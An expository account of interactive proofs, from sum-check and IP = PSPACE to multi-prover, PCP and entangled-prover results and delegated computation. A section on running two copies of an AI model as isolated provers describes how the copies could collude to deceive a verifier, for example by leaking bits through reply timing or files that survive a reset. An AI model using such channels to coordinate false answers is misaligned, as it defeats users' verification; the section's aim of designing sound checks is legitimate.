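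The verifier therefore merges the claims two at a time. For two *r* × *r* matrices *C* and *D*, the permanent of *C* + *x*(*D* − *C*) is a polynomial in *x* of degree at most *r*. It equals the permanent of *C* at *x* = 0 and of *D* at *x* = 1. The prover sends this polynomial, and the verifier checks its values at 0 and 1 against the two claims. The verifier then draws a random *x*, which leaves one claim about one matrix. If either original claim was false, the new one is also false, except with probability at most *r*/*p*. Repeating these steps shrinks the matrix to a single entry, which the verifier can read.

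Lund and colleagues recalled that most theorists had believed interactive proofs could confirm little more than certificates can, and that coNP was out of reach. Fortnow and Sipser had constructed a black box relative to which some problem in coNP has no interactive proof, so any protocol for coNP would have to use the internal structure of the formula, as the translation into a polynomial does. Babai thought it took considerable courage to try anything as hard as the permanent. On 27 November, Nisan announced a protocol for it with several provers, and the version with one prover followed on 13 December. The second announcement set off a race to extend the result to all of PSPACE, which Babai estimated probably involved more than a dozen people. Shamir announced on 26 December that he had succeeded.

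### Quantified formulas

Shamir's result concerns quantified formulas, in which every variable is introduced by "for every" or "there is". The claim that I can win from a given Hex position has this form: there is a move for me such that for every reply there is a move for me, and so on until I connect my two sides. Deciding whether a quantified formula is true is PSPACE-complete, so every problem in PSPACE translates into it in polynomial time. An interactive proof for quantified formulas therefore gives one for every problem in PSPACE.

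The sum-check protocol needs only a small change. "There is" still becomes a sum over 0 and 1, because a sum of non-negative terms is positive if any of them is. "For every" becomes a product, which is zero if either factor is. For the claim "For every *x*₁ there are *x*₂ and *x*₃ that make the formula true", the prover sends the same first polynomial as before, 2*X* + 1, but the verifier multiplies its values at 0 and 1 instead of adding them. The product is 1 × 3 = 3, which is not zero, so the claim is true if the polynomial is correct. The later rounds, which test the polynomial, do not change.

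Each "for every" multiplies two polynomials in the variables that come before it, which can double their degree. After 50 such quantifiers the degree may reach 2^50, and the prover would have to send a polynomial with about 10^15 coefficients.

Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, kept the degree low by adding dummy variables to the formula. Shen then found a simpler method, now standard, which replaces every power of a variable with the variable itself. This doesn't change the polynomial's value when the variables are 0 or 1, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. For example, 9*X*² + 73*X* + 20 becomes 82*X* + 20 modulo 101, and both equal 20 at *X* = 0 and 1 at *X* = 1.

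The two polynomials differ at inputs other than 0 and 1, so the verifier needs an extra round to check the replacement. Suppose the prover claims that the reduced polynomial equals 64 at *X* = 3. The prover has to send the original polynomial, 9*X*² + 73*X* + 20. The reduced polynomial is the straight line through the original's values at 0 and 1, so the verifier calculates its value at 3 as 3 × 1 + (1 − 3) × 20 = −37, which is 64 modulo 101. The verifier then draws a new random number to replace 3, and the prover has to prove the original polynomial's value there. A false claim becomes a true one in this step only if the new number is one of the few values where the polynomial the prover sent agrees with the correct one.

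The protocol reduces the degree of every remaining variable once for each quantifier. With *n* variables, there are *n* rounds for the quantifiers and *n*(*n* + 1)/2 for the reductions, or 5,150 in all when *n* = 100. No degree exceeds 2 except in the innermost batch of reductions, which deals with the original formula. For 100 variables and 300 brackets of three, the degrees across all rounds add up to at most 10,900, so the error is at most 10,900/*p*.

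The choice of prime needs more care here, because repeated products can make the value of a true formula very large, and that value might be a multiple of *p*. An honest prover can choose a prime that does not divide it. Letting the prover choose does not help a liar, because the value of a false formula is zero modulo every prime.

Every problem in PSPACE therefore has an interactive proof with one prover. Since swapping "yes" and "no" turns a problem in PSPACE into another one in PSPACE, the oracle can prove whichever answer is true. For example, it can prove to a weak verifier whether a Hex position is won or lost, and whether a formula is satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

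### Why one prover can go no further

A verifier questioning a single prover cannot check answers to problems outside PSPACE, whatever questions it asks, because a machine with polynomial memory can compute the best possible prover's chance of convincing the verifier.

For a fixed verifier and instance, the possible conversations form a tree. The root is the start of the conversation, each branch is a possible message, and each path ends in acceptance or rejection. Goldreich and Håstad (1997), in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication*, describe how to give each point in the tree a value, working back from the ends. Acceptance has value 1 and rejection has value 0. Where the verifier speaks next, the value is the average of the values its possible messages lead to, weighted by the messages' probabilities. Where the prover speaks next, the value is the maximum,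 because the best prover picks the message most likely to lead to acceptance. The value at the root is the highest probability of acceptance that any prover can achieve.

In one round of the graph test with isomorphic graphs, the answers "first" and "second" are each correct with probability 1/2 for any shuffled graph, so the maximum is 1/2. The value at the root is the average over all shuffled graphs, which is also 1/2.

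The tree is exponentially large, but a machine can explore one path at a time and store only the current path and a running total or maximum for each point on it. If the verifier keeps its coins secret, the machine can calculate the probability of each message by going through all the coin sequences that fit the conversation so far, reusing the same memory for each. A path has polynomially many messages of polynomial length, so polynomial memory is enough. The value at the root is at least 2/3 if the answer is "yes" and at most 1/3 otherwise, so the machine can solve the problem by itself, although it may take exponential time. Babai credits this upper bound to earlier work by Papadimitriou.

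Together the two results give IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. One untrusted oracle can therefore prove to a weak verifier which player wins from any Hex position on an *n* × *n* board. Chess on an *n* × *n* board with no limit on the number of moves is EXP-complete, so one oracle could do the same for every chess position only if PSPACE = EXP, which most theorists doubt.

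### The price of fewer rounds

The sum-check protocol needs one round for each variable. The verifier can use fewer rounds by handling ten variables at once, but then the prover has to send a polynomial in ten variables. If the polynomial has degree 2 in each variable, it can have 3^10, or 59,049, coefficients.

Babai and Moran showed how to halve the number of messages in any interactive proof, as long as at least two remain. Repeating this a fixed number of times can reduce a conversation of, say, ten messages to two, in which the verifier sends random bits and the prover replies, but the messages get longer. Selman and Sengupta (2004), in *Polylogarithmic-round Interactive Proofs for coNP Collapse the Exponential Hierarchy*, calculated that reducing *m* messages of *l* bits to two takes about *l*^(*m*−1) random bits, up to a factor that depends on *m*. For *l* = 1,000, that is about a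 billion bits when *m* = 4, but about 10^297 when *m* = 100. The method stays polynomial only if the number of messages does not grow with the length of the question.

There is good evidence that interactive proofs for coNP need a number of rounds that grows with the input size. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos proved in 1987 that if every problem in coNP had an interactive proof with a constant number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is the family of problems that use a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every". NP, with a single "there is", is on the first level. Most theorists believe that each additional alternation allows harder problems, which would rule out such a collapse.

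Babai gives a short proof. Take a claim of the form "There is a *y* such that for every *z* some easily checked condition holds". Once *y* is fixed, the rest is a claim in coNP. The prover can send *y* and then, by assumption, prove the rest in a constant number of rounds. Babai and Moran's method shortens the whole conversation to two messages, with the verifier's coins first. After a standard adjustment removes the few unlucky tosses, the claim becomes "For every set of coin tosses there is a convincing reply". So every claim that starts with "there is" and continues with "for every" can be rewritten in the opposite order. In a longer chain, each swap puts quantifiers of the same kind side by side, where they merge, and repeating this leaves only two.

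The protocol for graph non-isomorphism has only two messages. If graph isomorphism were NP-complete, every problem in coNP would have a two-message proof, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Graph isomorphism is therefore probably easier than the Round Table problem, and a search for a similar shuffling trick to prove seatings impossible will probably fail.

There is weaker evidence that coNP also needs more than a very slowly growing number of rounds. Selman and Sengupta showed that if polylogarithmically many rounds (some fixed power of log *n*) were enough, the exponential-time version of the hierarchy would collapse to its third level, but theorists have less reason to be confident about that hierarchy. The best known protocol for coNP still takes a number of rounds proportional to the number of variables. In *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, Goldreich, Vadhan and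 Wigderson (2002) found that extra messages probably help at every scale. Under an unproved but plausible assumption about how hard it is to count satisfying choices, they showed that for any reasonable function *m*(*n*), some problem has a proof with *m*(*n*) messages but none in which the number of messages grows more slowly than *m*(*n*).

### The price of fewer bits

A conversation with an oracle also has to be reasonably long to help the user solve a hard problem. Goldreich and Håstad proved that if the two sides exchange at most *c* bits in total, the user can solve the problem without the oracle, in randomised time 2^*O*(*c*) multiplied by a polynomial in *n*. There are only about 2^*c* possible conversations, so the user can build a tree of them all and estimate the values at its ends from a random sample of coin sequences. For 20 bits, that is about a million conversations, which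 a computer can go through quickly. If *c* grows only as fast as log *n*, the calculation takes polynomial time, so the user doesn't need the oracle.

One can also count only the prover's bits, since those carry the proof. When the verifier's coins are public, the result is nearly the same, with *c* log *c* in place of *c* in the exponent. No such result is known for secret coins. In the graph test, which uses secret coins, the prover sends only one bit per round, and nobody knows how to solve graph isomorphism in polynomial time.

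But secret coins probably don't help much with the hardest problems in NP. Goldreich and colleagues showed that if a problem has a proof in which an honest prover always succeeds and sends at most *b* bits, then its "no" answers have written proofs that a verifier can check in time 2^*b* times a polynomial. So if such a prover needed only about log *n* bits to convince a verifier that a formula is satisfiable, NP would equal coNP. Even if the honest prover could sometimes fail, a proof of satisfiability that used logarithmically many bits in a constant number of rounds would give every problem in coNP a constant-round proof, which would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

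These limits apply only to proofs with statistical soundness. Kilian showed in 1992 that a conversation of polylogarithmic length can confirm any claim in NP if suitable cryptographic hash functions exist, but his protocol has only computational soundness.

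## Exponentially long proofs read at a few points

A polynomial-time verifier cannot read an exponentially long proof, but it can look up any bit it chooses. A proof of 2^100 bits (about 10^30) is far more than all the world's computers could store, yet the address of any one bit takes only 100 bits to write. The verifier can pick an address at random, look up the bit there and repeat this thousands of times. For now, suppose that the whole proof already exists and cannot change.

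### A formula too long to write down

Succinct-SAT is the satisfiability problem for exponentially long formulas that follow a regular pattern. The user and the prover are given only a small circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates that describes the formula. Each clause of the formula consists of three variables, some of which may be negated, joined by "or". Given a clause's number, the circuit outputs the clause's three variables and which of them are negated. A circuit with 100 input bits can describe a formula with 2^100 clauses.

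Every problem in NEXP reduces to Succinct-SAT in polynomial time. An exponential-time verifier's computation can be written as an exponentially large table with one row for each step. Each cell depends on only a few neighbouring cells, by the same rule throughout the table, so a small circuit can describe all the conditions that a valid table must meet.

The obvious proof that such a formula is satisfiable is a list of the values of all its variables. The verifier can choose a random clause, run the circuit to find the clause's three variables, look up their values and check that they satisfy it. But an unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that violates only one of 2^100 clauses. A million random checks would find that clause with probability less than 1 in 10^24.

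### Spreading each error over the whole proof

In 1991 Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, got round this by having the prover write the assignment as the values of a polynomial. Take just four variables, with addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11 and values 1, 0, 1 and 1. The polynomial

*A*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *y* + *xy*

has these values when *x* and *y* are the two bits of the address. It is multilinear, which means that no variable appears with a power above one, and it is the only multilinear polynomial that fits these four values. The proof lists its values modulo 101 for all 10,201 pairs of numbers from 0 to 100.

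If the variable at 01 had the value 1 instead of 0, the polynomial would be the constant 1. The two polynomials differ by (1 − *x*)*y*, which is zero only at the 201 pairs where *x* = 1 or *y* = 0. Changing one of the four bits therefore changes 10,000 of the 10,201 entries.

The same thing happens with 2^100 variables, except that the polynomial has 100 variables, one for each bit of the address. Modulo the prime 2^61 − 1, two different multilinear polynomials in 100 variables agree on fewer than one entry in 10^16. An address in the new table is 100 numbers of 61 bits each, or 6,100 bits, which the verifier can still write down easily.

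### The low-degree test

A dishonest prover might fill the table with numbers that don't come from any multilinear polynomial, so the verifier has to test for this. Fixing all but one of the variables in a multilinear polynomial leaves a linear function of the remaining variable. With *y* = 3, for example, *A* is 3*x* − 2, and the entries for *x* = 0, 1 and 2 are 99, 1 and 4, each 3 more than the last modulo 101. For each variable, the verifier picks a random line along which only that variable changes, reads some random entries on it and rejects the proof if no linear function fits them. It repeats this for many lines.

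A table that is linear along every such line is multilinear. It is much harder to show that a table nearly linear along nearly every line agrees almost everywhere with a single multilinear polynomial. Babai and colleagues proved this by working up from lines to planes and then to slices of higher dimension, pasting together the polynomials that fit parallel slices. Each pasting loses some accuracy, and over 100 dimensions the losses could ruin the result. But they found that a table with few bad lines that agrees even roughly with a multilinear polynomial must agree with it closely, so they could restore the accuracy after every step.

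The test runs in polynomial time but is too slow to be practical. With the constants in their proof, testing a table in 100 dimensions with an error below one in 200 million requires about 10^20 lookups, which would take about 4,000 years at a billion a second. Mario Szegedy soon found a more efficient test with a simpler proof.

No such test can rule out a few altered entries, but they do little harm because the verifier later reads only three random entries of the table, which are probably all unaltered. It in effect checks the one multilinear polynomial that the table nearly matches, and the assignment that this polynomial encodes.

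### Checking every clause at once

The verifier now has to check that the encoded assignment satisfies all 2^100 clauses. It uses the sum-check protocol to confirm that the number of unsatisfied clauses is zero.

Each pair of a clause number and a list of values for the circuit's gates has a term. The term equals 1 if the list is what the circuit computes for that clause number and the assignment breaks the resulting clause, and 0 otherwise. Each clause number has only one correct list, so the terms add up to the number of broken clauses, which should be zero. If the circuit has 100 input bits and 1,000 gates, there are 2^1100 terms, and the sum-check protocol takes 1,100 rounds.

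At the end of the protocol, the verifier must evaluate one term with random numbers in place of the bits. To do this, it looks up the values of the polynomial *A* at three random addresses in the table. The prover supplied the table, and the low-degree test has shown that nearly all of its values agree with a single low-degree polynomial.

A cheater could still encode values such as 5 or −3 where there should be a 0 or a 1, and make the terms cancel. Babai and colleagues therefore square each term and add the square of *a*(*a* − 1) for each value *a* in the assignment, which is zero only if *a* is 0 or 1. A sum of squares of whole numbers is zero only if every square is zero. This is not true modulo a prime (1² + 2² is 0 modulo 5), so they also give a version for modular arithmetic, which multiplies the terms by successive powers of a random number. If any term is nonzero, the weighted sum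 is a nonzero polynomial in the random number, and it is unlikely to be zero if the random number is chosen from a large enough range.

The prover can conduct the sum-check protocol as a conversation, or the book can include the prover's replies to every possible sequence of random numbers. Including them makes the book longer, but its length is still exponential, and the verifier reads only the replies to the numbers it draws.

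### Why the proof must not change

All these tests assume that every entry in the proof was fixed before the verifier chose where to look. A single prover answering questions need not fix its answers in advance. When the verifier asks for the last three entries, the prover already knows what result would pass the final check and can make up entries that give it. Asking the same question twice doesn't help, because the prover can remember its first answer and repeat it.

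A single prover that can adapt its answers to earlier questions can prove only claims in PSPACE, while a fixed table of answers can prove any claim in NEXP. Babai and colleagues called this a "seemingly slight difference" with an "apparently huge" effect. A user with only one prover can use cryptography to make it commit to a table, but this gives only computational soundness.

### Two suspects in separate rooms

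In 1988, Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson found that a verifier can also hold a prover to its answers by questioning a second prover separately. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, compare the provers to two people suspected of robbing a bank together. Innocent suspects can convince the police more easily if they are questioned in separate rooms and their stories still match.

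The verifier runs the whole protocol with one prover, Alice, including every lookup in the table. It then picks one of these lookups at random and asks the other prover, Bob, for the same entry. If the answers differ, it rejects.

Bob sees only one question, so his answer cannot depend on the others. His answers to all possible questions therefore form a fixed table, although nobody writes it out. If the claim is false, this table would almost certainly fail the tests, so to pass, Alice must give at least one answer that differs from it. If the verifier makes 1,000 lookups and only one of Alice's answers differs from Bob's table, the verifier catches her with probability 1 in 1,000. Repeating the procedure 20,000 times with fresh random numbers reduces the chance of a successful lie to about 1 in 500 million.

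Two provers can therefore prove any claim that has an exponentially long proof of this kind. Fortnow and colleagues showed the converse. For any number of provers, a table could list each prover's answer to every series of questions it might receive, and the verifier could consult the table instead. The two kinds of proof are therefore equally powerful, and two provers can prove anything that a larger number can.

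This also shows that every problem in MIP, the class of problems that have interactive proofs with several provers, is in NEXP. A verifier with exponential time can read the whole table, go through every possible sequence of coin tosses and count how many lead to acceptance. Together with the protocol for Succinct-SAT, this gives MIP = NEXP.

Two oracles can therefore prove to a weak verifier which player wins from any position in chess on an *n* × *n* board, because this problem is in EXP, which lies within NEXP and is closed under complement. Babai and colleagues showed that honest oracles need only exponential time to do this. For NEXP problems in general, the oracles can confirm only "yes" answers.

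P is provably smaller than NEXP, so this was the first proof system with an efficient verifier for problems known to have no polynomial-time algorithm. But the verifier uses randomness, and nobody has proved that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can't solve every problem in NEXP without provers, though few theorists think they can.

The 20,000 repetitions have to happen one after another. In an earlier version of their paper, Fortnow and colleagues assumed that the error would shrink just as fast if the verifier asked the questions for all the repetitions at once, but they later found that this was wrong. Cheating provers can coordinate their answers across the parallel copies and do better than they could if the copies were independent. Other researchers still managed later to build a two-prover, one-round proof system for all of NEXP with exponentially small error.

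### Reading three bits of an ordinary proof

The same ideas apply to proofs of ordinary length. A *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, is a written proof that a verifier checks by tossing coins and reading only the few bits the tosses select. PCP(*r*, *q*) is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have such proofs when the verifier tosses *r* coins and reads *q* bits. In this notation, the result for exponentially long proofs is that NEXP equals PCP(*r*, *q*) with *r* and *q* polynomial in *n*.

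For problems in NP, the verifier can read far fewer bits. In an early result by Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy, it tosses about log *n* coins and reads about (log *n*)³ bits (Beame and Sabharwal 2004, *The PCP Theorem*). For a formula of a million symbols, that is about 8,000 bits, up to a constant factor. In 1992, Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy built on work by Arora and Safra to complete the PCP theorem, which reduces this to a fixed number of bits, however long the formula is. Three bits are enough (Harsha 2004, *Robust PCPs of Proximity and Shorter PCPs*).

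Reading only three bits cannot give much confidence. In Johan Håstad's version, the verifier almost always accepts a correct proof and accepts any proof of a false claim with probability only slightly above one half. Suppose these probabilities are 99.9 per cent and 50.1 per cent. If the verifier makes 20 such checks, reading 60 bits in total, and accepts only if all of them pass, it accepts a false claim less than one time in a million and rejects a correct proof about 2 per cent of the time.

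The PCP theorem does not let the verifier confirm any new claims. If the verifier tosses only *c* log *n* coins, there are about *n*^*c* possible outcomes, so across all of them it can look at only polynomially many bits. The proof is therefore an ordinary certificate in a different format, and a verifier could read all of it in polynomial time.

The verifier doesn't have to read the whole proof. If someone rewrote the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples as a PCP, a single bad step would make a large fraction of the three-bit checks fail. However, the rewritten proof would be even longer, and the user would have to store it where the oracle could not change it. The theorem saves what the lecture notes *CSE 533* call "proof accesses", but the verifier still has to read the formula and work out which bits to look up.

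The first proofs of the theorem were perhaps up to 100 pages long. In April 2005 Irit Dinur gave a proof about a dozen pages long. The theorem requires a precise mathematical claim, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem is false in general when the claim depends on a black box.

### What isolation has to exclude

*MIP\* = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) uses a small example to show what the provers can gain from different kinds of contact. Two provers, Alice and Bob, claim they can colour the corners of a graph with two colours so that neighbouring corners almost always differ. The verifier picks a random edge and sends each prover a randomly chosen end of it. They must name the same colour if they receive the same corner, and different colours if they receive different corners.

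Suppose the graph is a pentagon and the provers claim that neighbours always differ. This is false because five is odd. For each kind of contact between the provers, the table shows their best chance of passing one round of the test, and what such provers can prove to a verifier using the best possible protocol.

| What Alice and Bob may use | Best chance on the pentagon | Problems whose "yes" answers they can prove |
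|---|---|---|
| A plan and random numbers agreed in advance | 90% | NEXP |
| Shared quantum entanglement | about 95% | RE |
| Any correlation that carries no message | 100% | EXP with many provers, PSPACE with two provers and one round |
| Messages during questioning | 100% | PSPACE |

A plan made in advance is harmless because it amounts to a colouring of the pentagon. At least one of the five edges must join two vertices of the same colour, and the verifier sends the two ends of that edge to different provers one time in ten. Agreeing on random numbers in advance only lets Alice and Bob choose between plans, none of which succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. The honest provers in the protocol for Succinct-SAT need such a plan, because a formula may have many satisfying assignments and they have to answer from the same one.

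If Alice and Bob can exchange messages freely during questioning, they can choose colours that suit the questions and always pass. They are then effectively a single prover, so they can prove only claims in PSPACE.

The third row concerns *no-signalling* provers, meaning that the answers of any group of them, taken alone, reveal nothing about the questions the others received. On the pentagon, a hypothetical device could give Alice and Bob the same random colour if their corners are the same, and opposite random colours if they are different. Each of them sees only a fair coin toss, so they cannot use the device to send a message, yet they always pass. *How to Delegate Computations* (Kalai, Raz and Rothblum, 2013) describes the same trick for colouring with three colours. No known physics allows such a device, but a protocol that is sound against all no-signalling provers would remain sound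 under any future physics in which nothing travels faster than light.

Kalai and colleagues proved that polynomially many no-signalling provers can prove exactly the claims in EXP. They cannot prove more because an exponential-time algorithm can calculate their best strategy by solving a linear program of exponential size. The unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of answers to each combination of questions, and the no-signalling condition is a set of linear equations in these unknowns.

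Ito's *Polynomial-Space Approximation of No-Signaling Provers* (2009) showed that with two no-signaling provers and one round, a verifier can confirm only problems in PSPACE. *Non-Signaling Proofs with O(√log n) Provers are in PSPACE* (2019) extends this limit to a slowly growing number of provers. Unless PSPACE equals EXP, a protocol for all of EXP needs more than O(√log n) provers.

### Entangled provers

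Measurements on two separated, entangled particles can be correlated in ways that no plan made in advance could produce, although neither side can use them to send a message. In the CHSH game, two separated players each receive a random bit and reply with a bit. They win if their replies differ when both received a 1 and match otherwise. The best plan made in advance wins 75 per cent of the time, while players who share entangled particles can win about 85 per cent.

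Entanglement might therefore help provers cheat in protocols that are sound against unentangled provers. In *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers* (2012), Ito and Vidick showed that the verifier can still check every problem in NEXP when the provers are entangled. According to Ji and colleagues, this is because entangled provers can do hardly any better than unentangled ones in the games built from the 1991 protocol.

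Honest provers can also use entanglement, which matters far more. Ji and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time verifier questioning two entangled provers can confirm the "yes" answers to every problem in RE, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can confirm in finite time, however long. RE includes the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops and which no algorithm can solve in general.

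Their proof uses games that provers can win only by measuring particular entangled states. The verifier makes Alice and Bob use the random results of these measurements as their questions, which can be much longer than any the verifier could ask. This compresses a test of whether a program halts within 2^*n* steps into one about as easy to run as a test for *n* steps. Ji and colleagues then applied the compression to its own output, which removed the limit on the number of steps. Entangled provers can win the final game every time if the program halts, but at most half the time if it never does.

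This result depends on the mathematical model of entanglement. In the usual model, Alice and Bob each hold a separate part of the quantum state. In a more general model, they share a single system, and the only requirement is that the order of their measurements makes no difference. Lin proved in *MIP^co = coRE* (2025) that provers in the general model can confirm the "yes" answers to exactly the complements of the problems in RE. They can prove that a program never halts, but not, in general, that it halts.

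Neither theorem gives a practical way to check an oracle. The honest provers may need entangled states so large that no algorithm can calculate an upper bound on their size from the program.

### Two copies of one AI model

A user might try to get two provers by running two copies of the same AI model. The copies would have the same training and could have agreed beforehand on a detailed plan to deceive the user, but soundness requires only that they not communicate while answering.

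Once questioning begins in a round, neither copy may learn anything about the other's questions until both have finished answering. The user would have to cut off network connections, shared files and memory, and less obvious channels such as the load on a shared processor. Babai and colleagues noted that the timing of messages could also carry information, and that the verifier can prevent this by fixing in advance who sends each message and when. The copies may communicate between rounds because the next round uses fresh random numbers.

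The speed of light can guarantee that two provers are isolated only for a short time. If they are 300 kilometres apart and both reply within a thousandth of a second, no message can have passed between them. If they are models that take one second to answer, they would have to be 300,000 kilometres apart, more than three quarters of the way to the Moon, so in practice the user has to rely on computer security to keep them from communicating.

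If the copies leak *b* bits to each other over the whole protocol, their chance of getting a false claim accepted grows by a factor of at most 2^*b*, because copies with no contact could guess those bits in advance and be right with probability 1/2^*b*. A protocol with an error of 2^−100 therefore has an error of at most 2^−80 after a leak of 20 bits.

But a leak in every round quickly adds up. In the protocol that compares one of Alice's 1,000 answers with Bob's, ten bits are enough to tell Alice which question Bob received. She can then match his answer to that question and lie about the others. If Bob could control when his reply arrives, and Alice could see the arrival time before answering, he could send her those ten bits as a delay of 0 to 1,023 milliseconds. One-round protocols with a very small error are safer in this respect because the copies have only one chance to leak information.

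A user who fully controls the computer could use just one copy of the model, restoring it to the same saved state before each question. The model would then have no memory of earlier questions, and if its random numbers were also reset, its answers would form a fixed table. This works only if nothing survives the reset, including notes the model left in files or on other machines.

Babai and colleagues applied the same idea to ordinary programs, whose answers are fixed in this sense. They showed that every EXP-complete problem has a program checker, which checks a program's answer by running the program on other inputs to the same problem. For example, a user can run a program meant to solve chess on an *n* × *n* board on one position, then use its answers about other positions as the proof. If the program is correct on every input, the checker accepts the answer with high probability. If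 the answer is wrong, the checker will almost certainly find that the program is faulty, even if its programmer knew exactly how the checker works.

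## Checking long computations cheaply: polynomial time

In theory, a verifier doesn't need an oracle for problems in P, because it can solve them itself. But a polynomial-time algorithm can take years on a large input, and a user who can't run it for that long still wants to know whether someone else's answer is right.

The interactive proofs for PSPACE don't help here because the honest prover has to do too much work. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, point out that for a computation with *s* bits of memory, the honest prover needs time exponential in *s* log *s*. The computation itself takes time at most exponential in *s*, so proving the answer can take far longer than finding it. Merlin could do this, but a real computer, including one that runs an AI system, could not. A useful protocol has to be doubly efficient, which means the honest prover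 runs in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work than the computation takes.

### Freivalds's test for matrix products

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple way to check a matrix product. Let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the oracle returns *C*, which has 51 in place of 50. The verifier picks a random column of numbers *r*, say (1, 1). It multiplies *B* by *r* to get (11, 15), then *A* by the result to get (41, 93). Multiplying *C* by *r* gives (41, 94). The two results would agree if *C* were the true product, so the verifier rejects *C*.

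The verifier would have missed the error if the second number in *r* had been 0. If it picks only zeros and ones, this happens half the time. If it picks whole numbers from 0 to 999,999, the probability falls to one in a million. For any other wrong matrix, the probability of missing the error is no higher. If *C* has a wrong entry in column *j*, then whatever the other numbers in *r* are, at most one value of the *j*th number makes the errors in that entry's row cancel.

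For *n* = 10,000, the usual way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³, or 10^12, multiplications. Strassen's faster method still takes more than 10^11. Freivalds's test multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes 3*n*², or 300 million, multiplications, over 3,000 times fewer than the usual method. The three matrices have 300 million entries in total, so the verifier does only one multiplication per entry. The oracle supplies only its answer, *C*, but it must commit to *C* before it sees *r*.

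Some other problems in P have certificates that are quick to check. Goldreich (2017), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, discusses cliques, which are groups of people who all know each other. To prove that a network of 10,000 people contains a clique of five, the oracle names the five, and the verifier looks up ten pairs. To rule out such a clique alone, the verifier would have to try almost 10^18 groups. But the number of cliques is a sum with one term for each choice of five people, so the oracle can use the sum-check protocol to prove that it is zero. The verifier then does only slightly more work than it takes to read the network, and an honest oracle needs only polynomial time because the clique size is fixed.

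### Working back through a circuit

In *Delegating Computation* (2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum gave a protocol for a much wider range of computations. They called their protocols "interactive proofs for muggles", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

The protocol treats a computation as a circuit. Its size *S* is the number of gates, and its depth *D* is the number of layers. Each gate takes its inputs from the layer before. The prover starts with a claim about the output. Each stage replaces a claim about one layer with a claim about the layer before it, until only a claim about the input is left. The verifier has the input, so it can check that claim itself.

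For example, a circuit might have inputs 3, 2, 1 and 4. The first layer multiplies them in pairs to get 6 and 4, and the second adds these to get 10. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, as in the sum-check protocol, but these numbers are so small that the reduction doesn't change them.

The prover claims that the output is 10. To describe the middle layer, it sends the straight line *V*(*x*) = 6 − 2*x*, which equals 6 at 0 and 4 at 1. The verifier checks that 6 + 4 = 10 and draws a random number, say 5. Since *V*(5) = −4, the prover now has to prove that the middle layer's line has the value −4 at 5.

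The inputs also define a polynomial *W*(*x*, *y*), linear in each variable, with *W*(0, 0) = 3, *W*(0, 1) = 2, *W*(1, 0) = 1 and *W*(1, 1) = 4. The two multiplication gates compute *W*(0, 0)*W*(0, 1) and *W*(1, 0)*W*(1, 1). The value of a straight line at 5 is −4 times its value at 0 plus 5 times its value at 1, so

*V*(5) = −4*W*(0, 0)*W*(0, 1) + 5*W*(1, 0)*W*(1, 1).

The weights −4 and 5 are the values of 9*x* − 4 at 0 and 1, so the right-hand side is the sum of (9*x* − 4)*W*(*x*, 0)*W*(*x*, 1) over *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, and the sum-check protocol applies. The prover expands this polynomial and sends −36*x*³ + 34*x*² + 46*x* − 24. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are −24 and 20, add up to −4. It then draws *x* = 2 at random, where the polynomial equals −84.

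To check this value, the verifier needs both *W*(2, 0) and *W*(2, 1). Checking them separately would double the number of claims at every layer, so the protocol merges them. The prover sends the line *W*(2, *y*) = 7*y* − 1, which is −1 at *y* = 0 and 6 at *y* = 1. The verifier checks that 14 × (−1) × 6 = −84, where 14 is the value of 9*x* − 4 at *x* = 2, and draws *y* = 3. This leaves the single claim that *W*(2, 3) = 20. The verifier computes *W*(2, 3) from the four inputs, gets 6 − 6 − 4 + 24 = 20, and accepts.

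A prover that claimed an output of 11 would have to start by sending a false line, such as 6 − *x*, and then prove that *V*(5) = 1. After that, it could avoid being caught only through a lucky random draw, as in the sum-check protocol. Otherwise it would end up making a false claim about *W*, which the verifier would detect by computing the true value from the inputs.

This small circuit is easier to evaluate than to check, but the protocol saves a lot of work on large ones. A layer of a billion gates takes fewer than a hundred rounds of sum-check. Unlike with an exponentially long proof, the prover doesn't have to commit to a table of values, because it has to justify each layer's values from the layer before.

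In a general circuit, the verifier also needs to know which gates feed which, and a full list of these connections is as long as the circuit. The protocol therefore requires a circuit that a short program can describe using very little memory. In Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol, the verifier asks the prover for the facts it needs about the connections, and the prover proves each answer with a simpler version of the same protocol.

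For an input of length *n*, the verifier runs in time *n* + *D*, up to logarithmic factors, and the honest prover runs in time polynomial in *S*. *Libra*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, later reduced the prover's time to a constant multiple of *S*, and so of the time needed to evaluate the circuit. The protocol is also statistically sound.

The verifier saves the most work when the circuit is wide and shallow. If a circuit has 10^12 gates in 100 layers, the verifier needs only some thousands of rounds. But if a program scrambles a number a billion times, and each step depends on the previous result, its circuit has at least a billion layers. The verifier then has to go through at least a billion stages, so it saves no work compared with running the program itself.

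### Long computations with little memory

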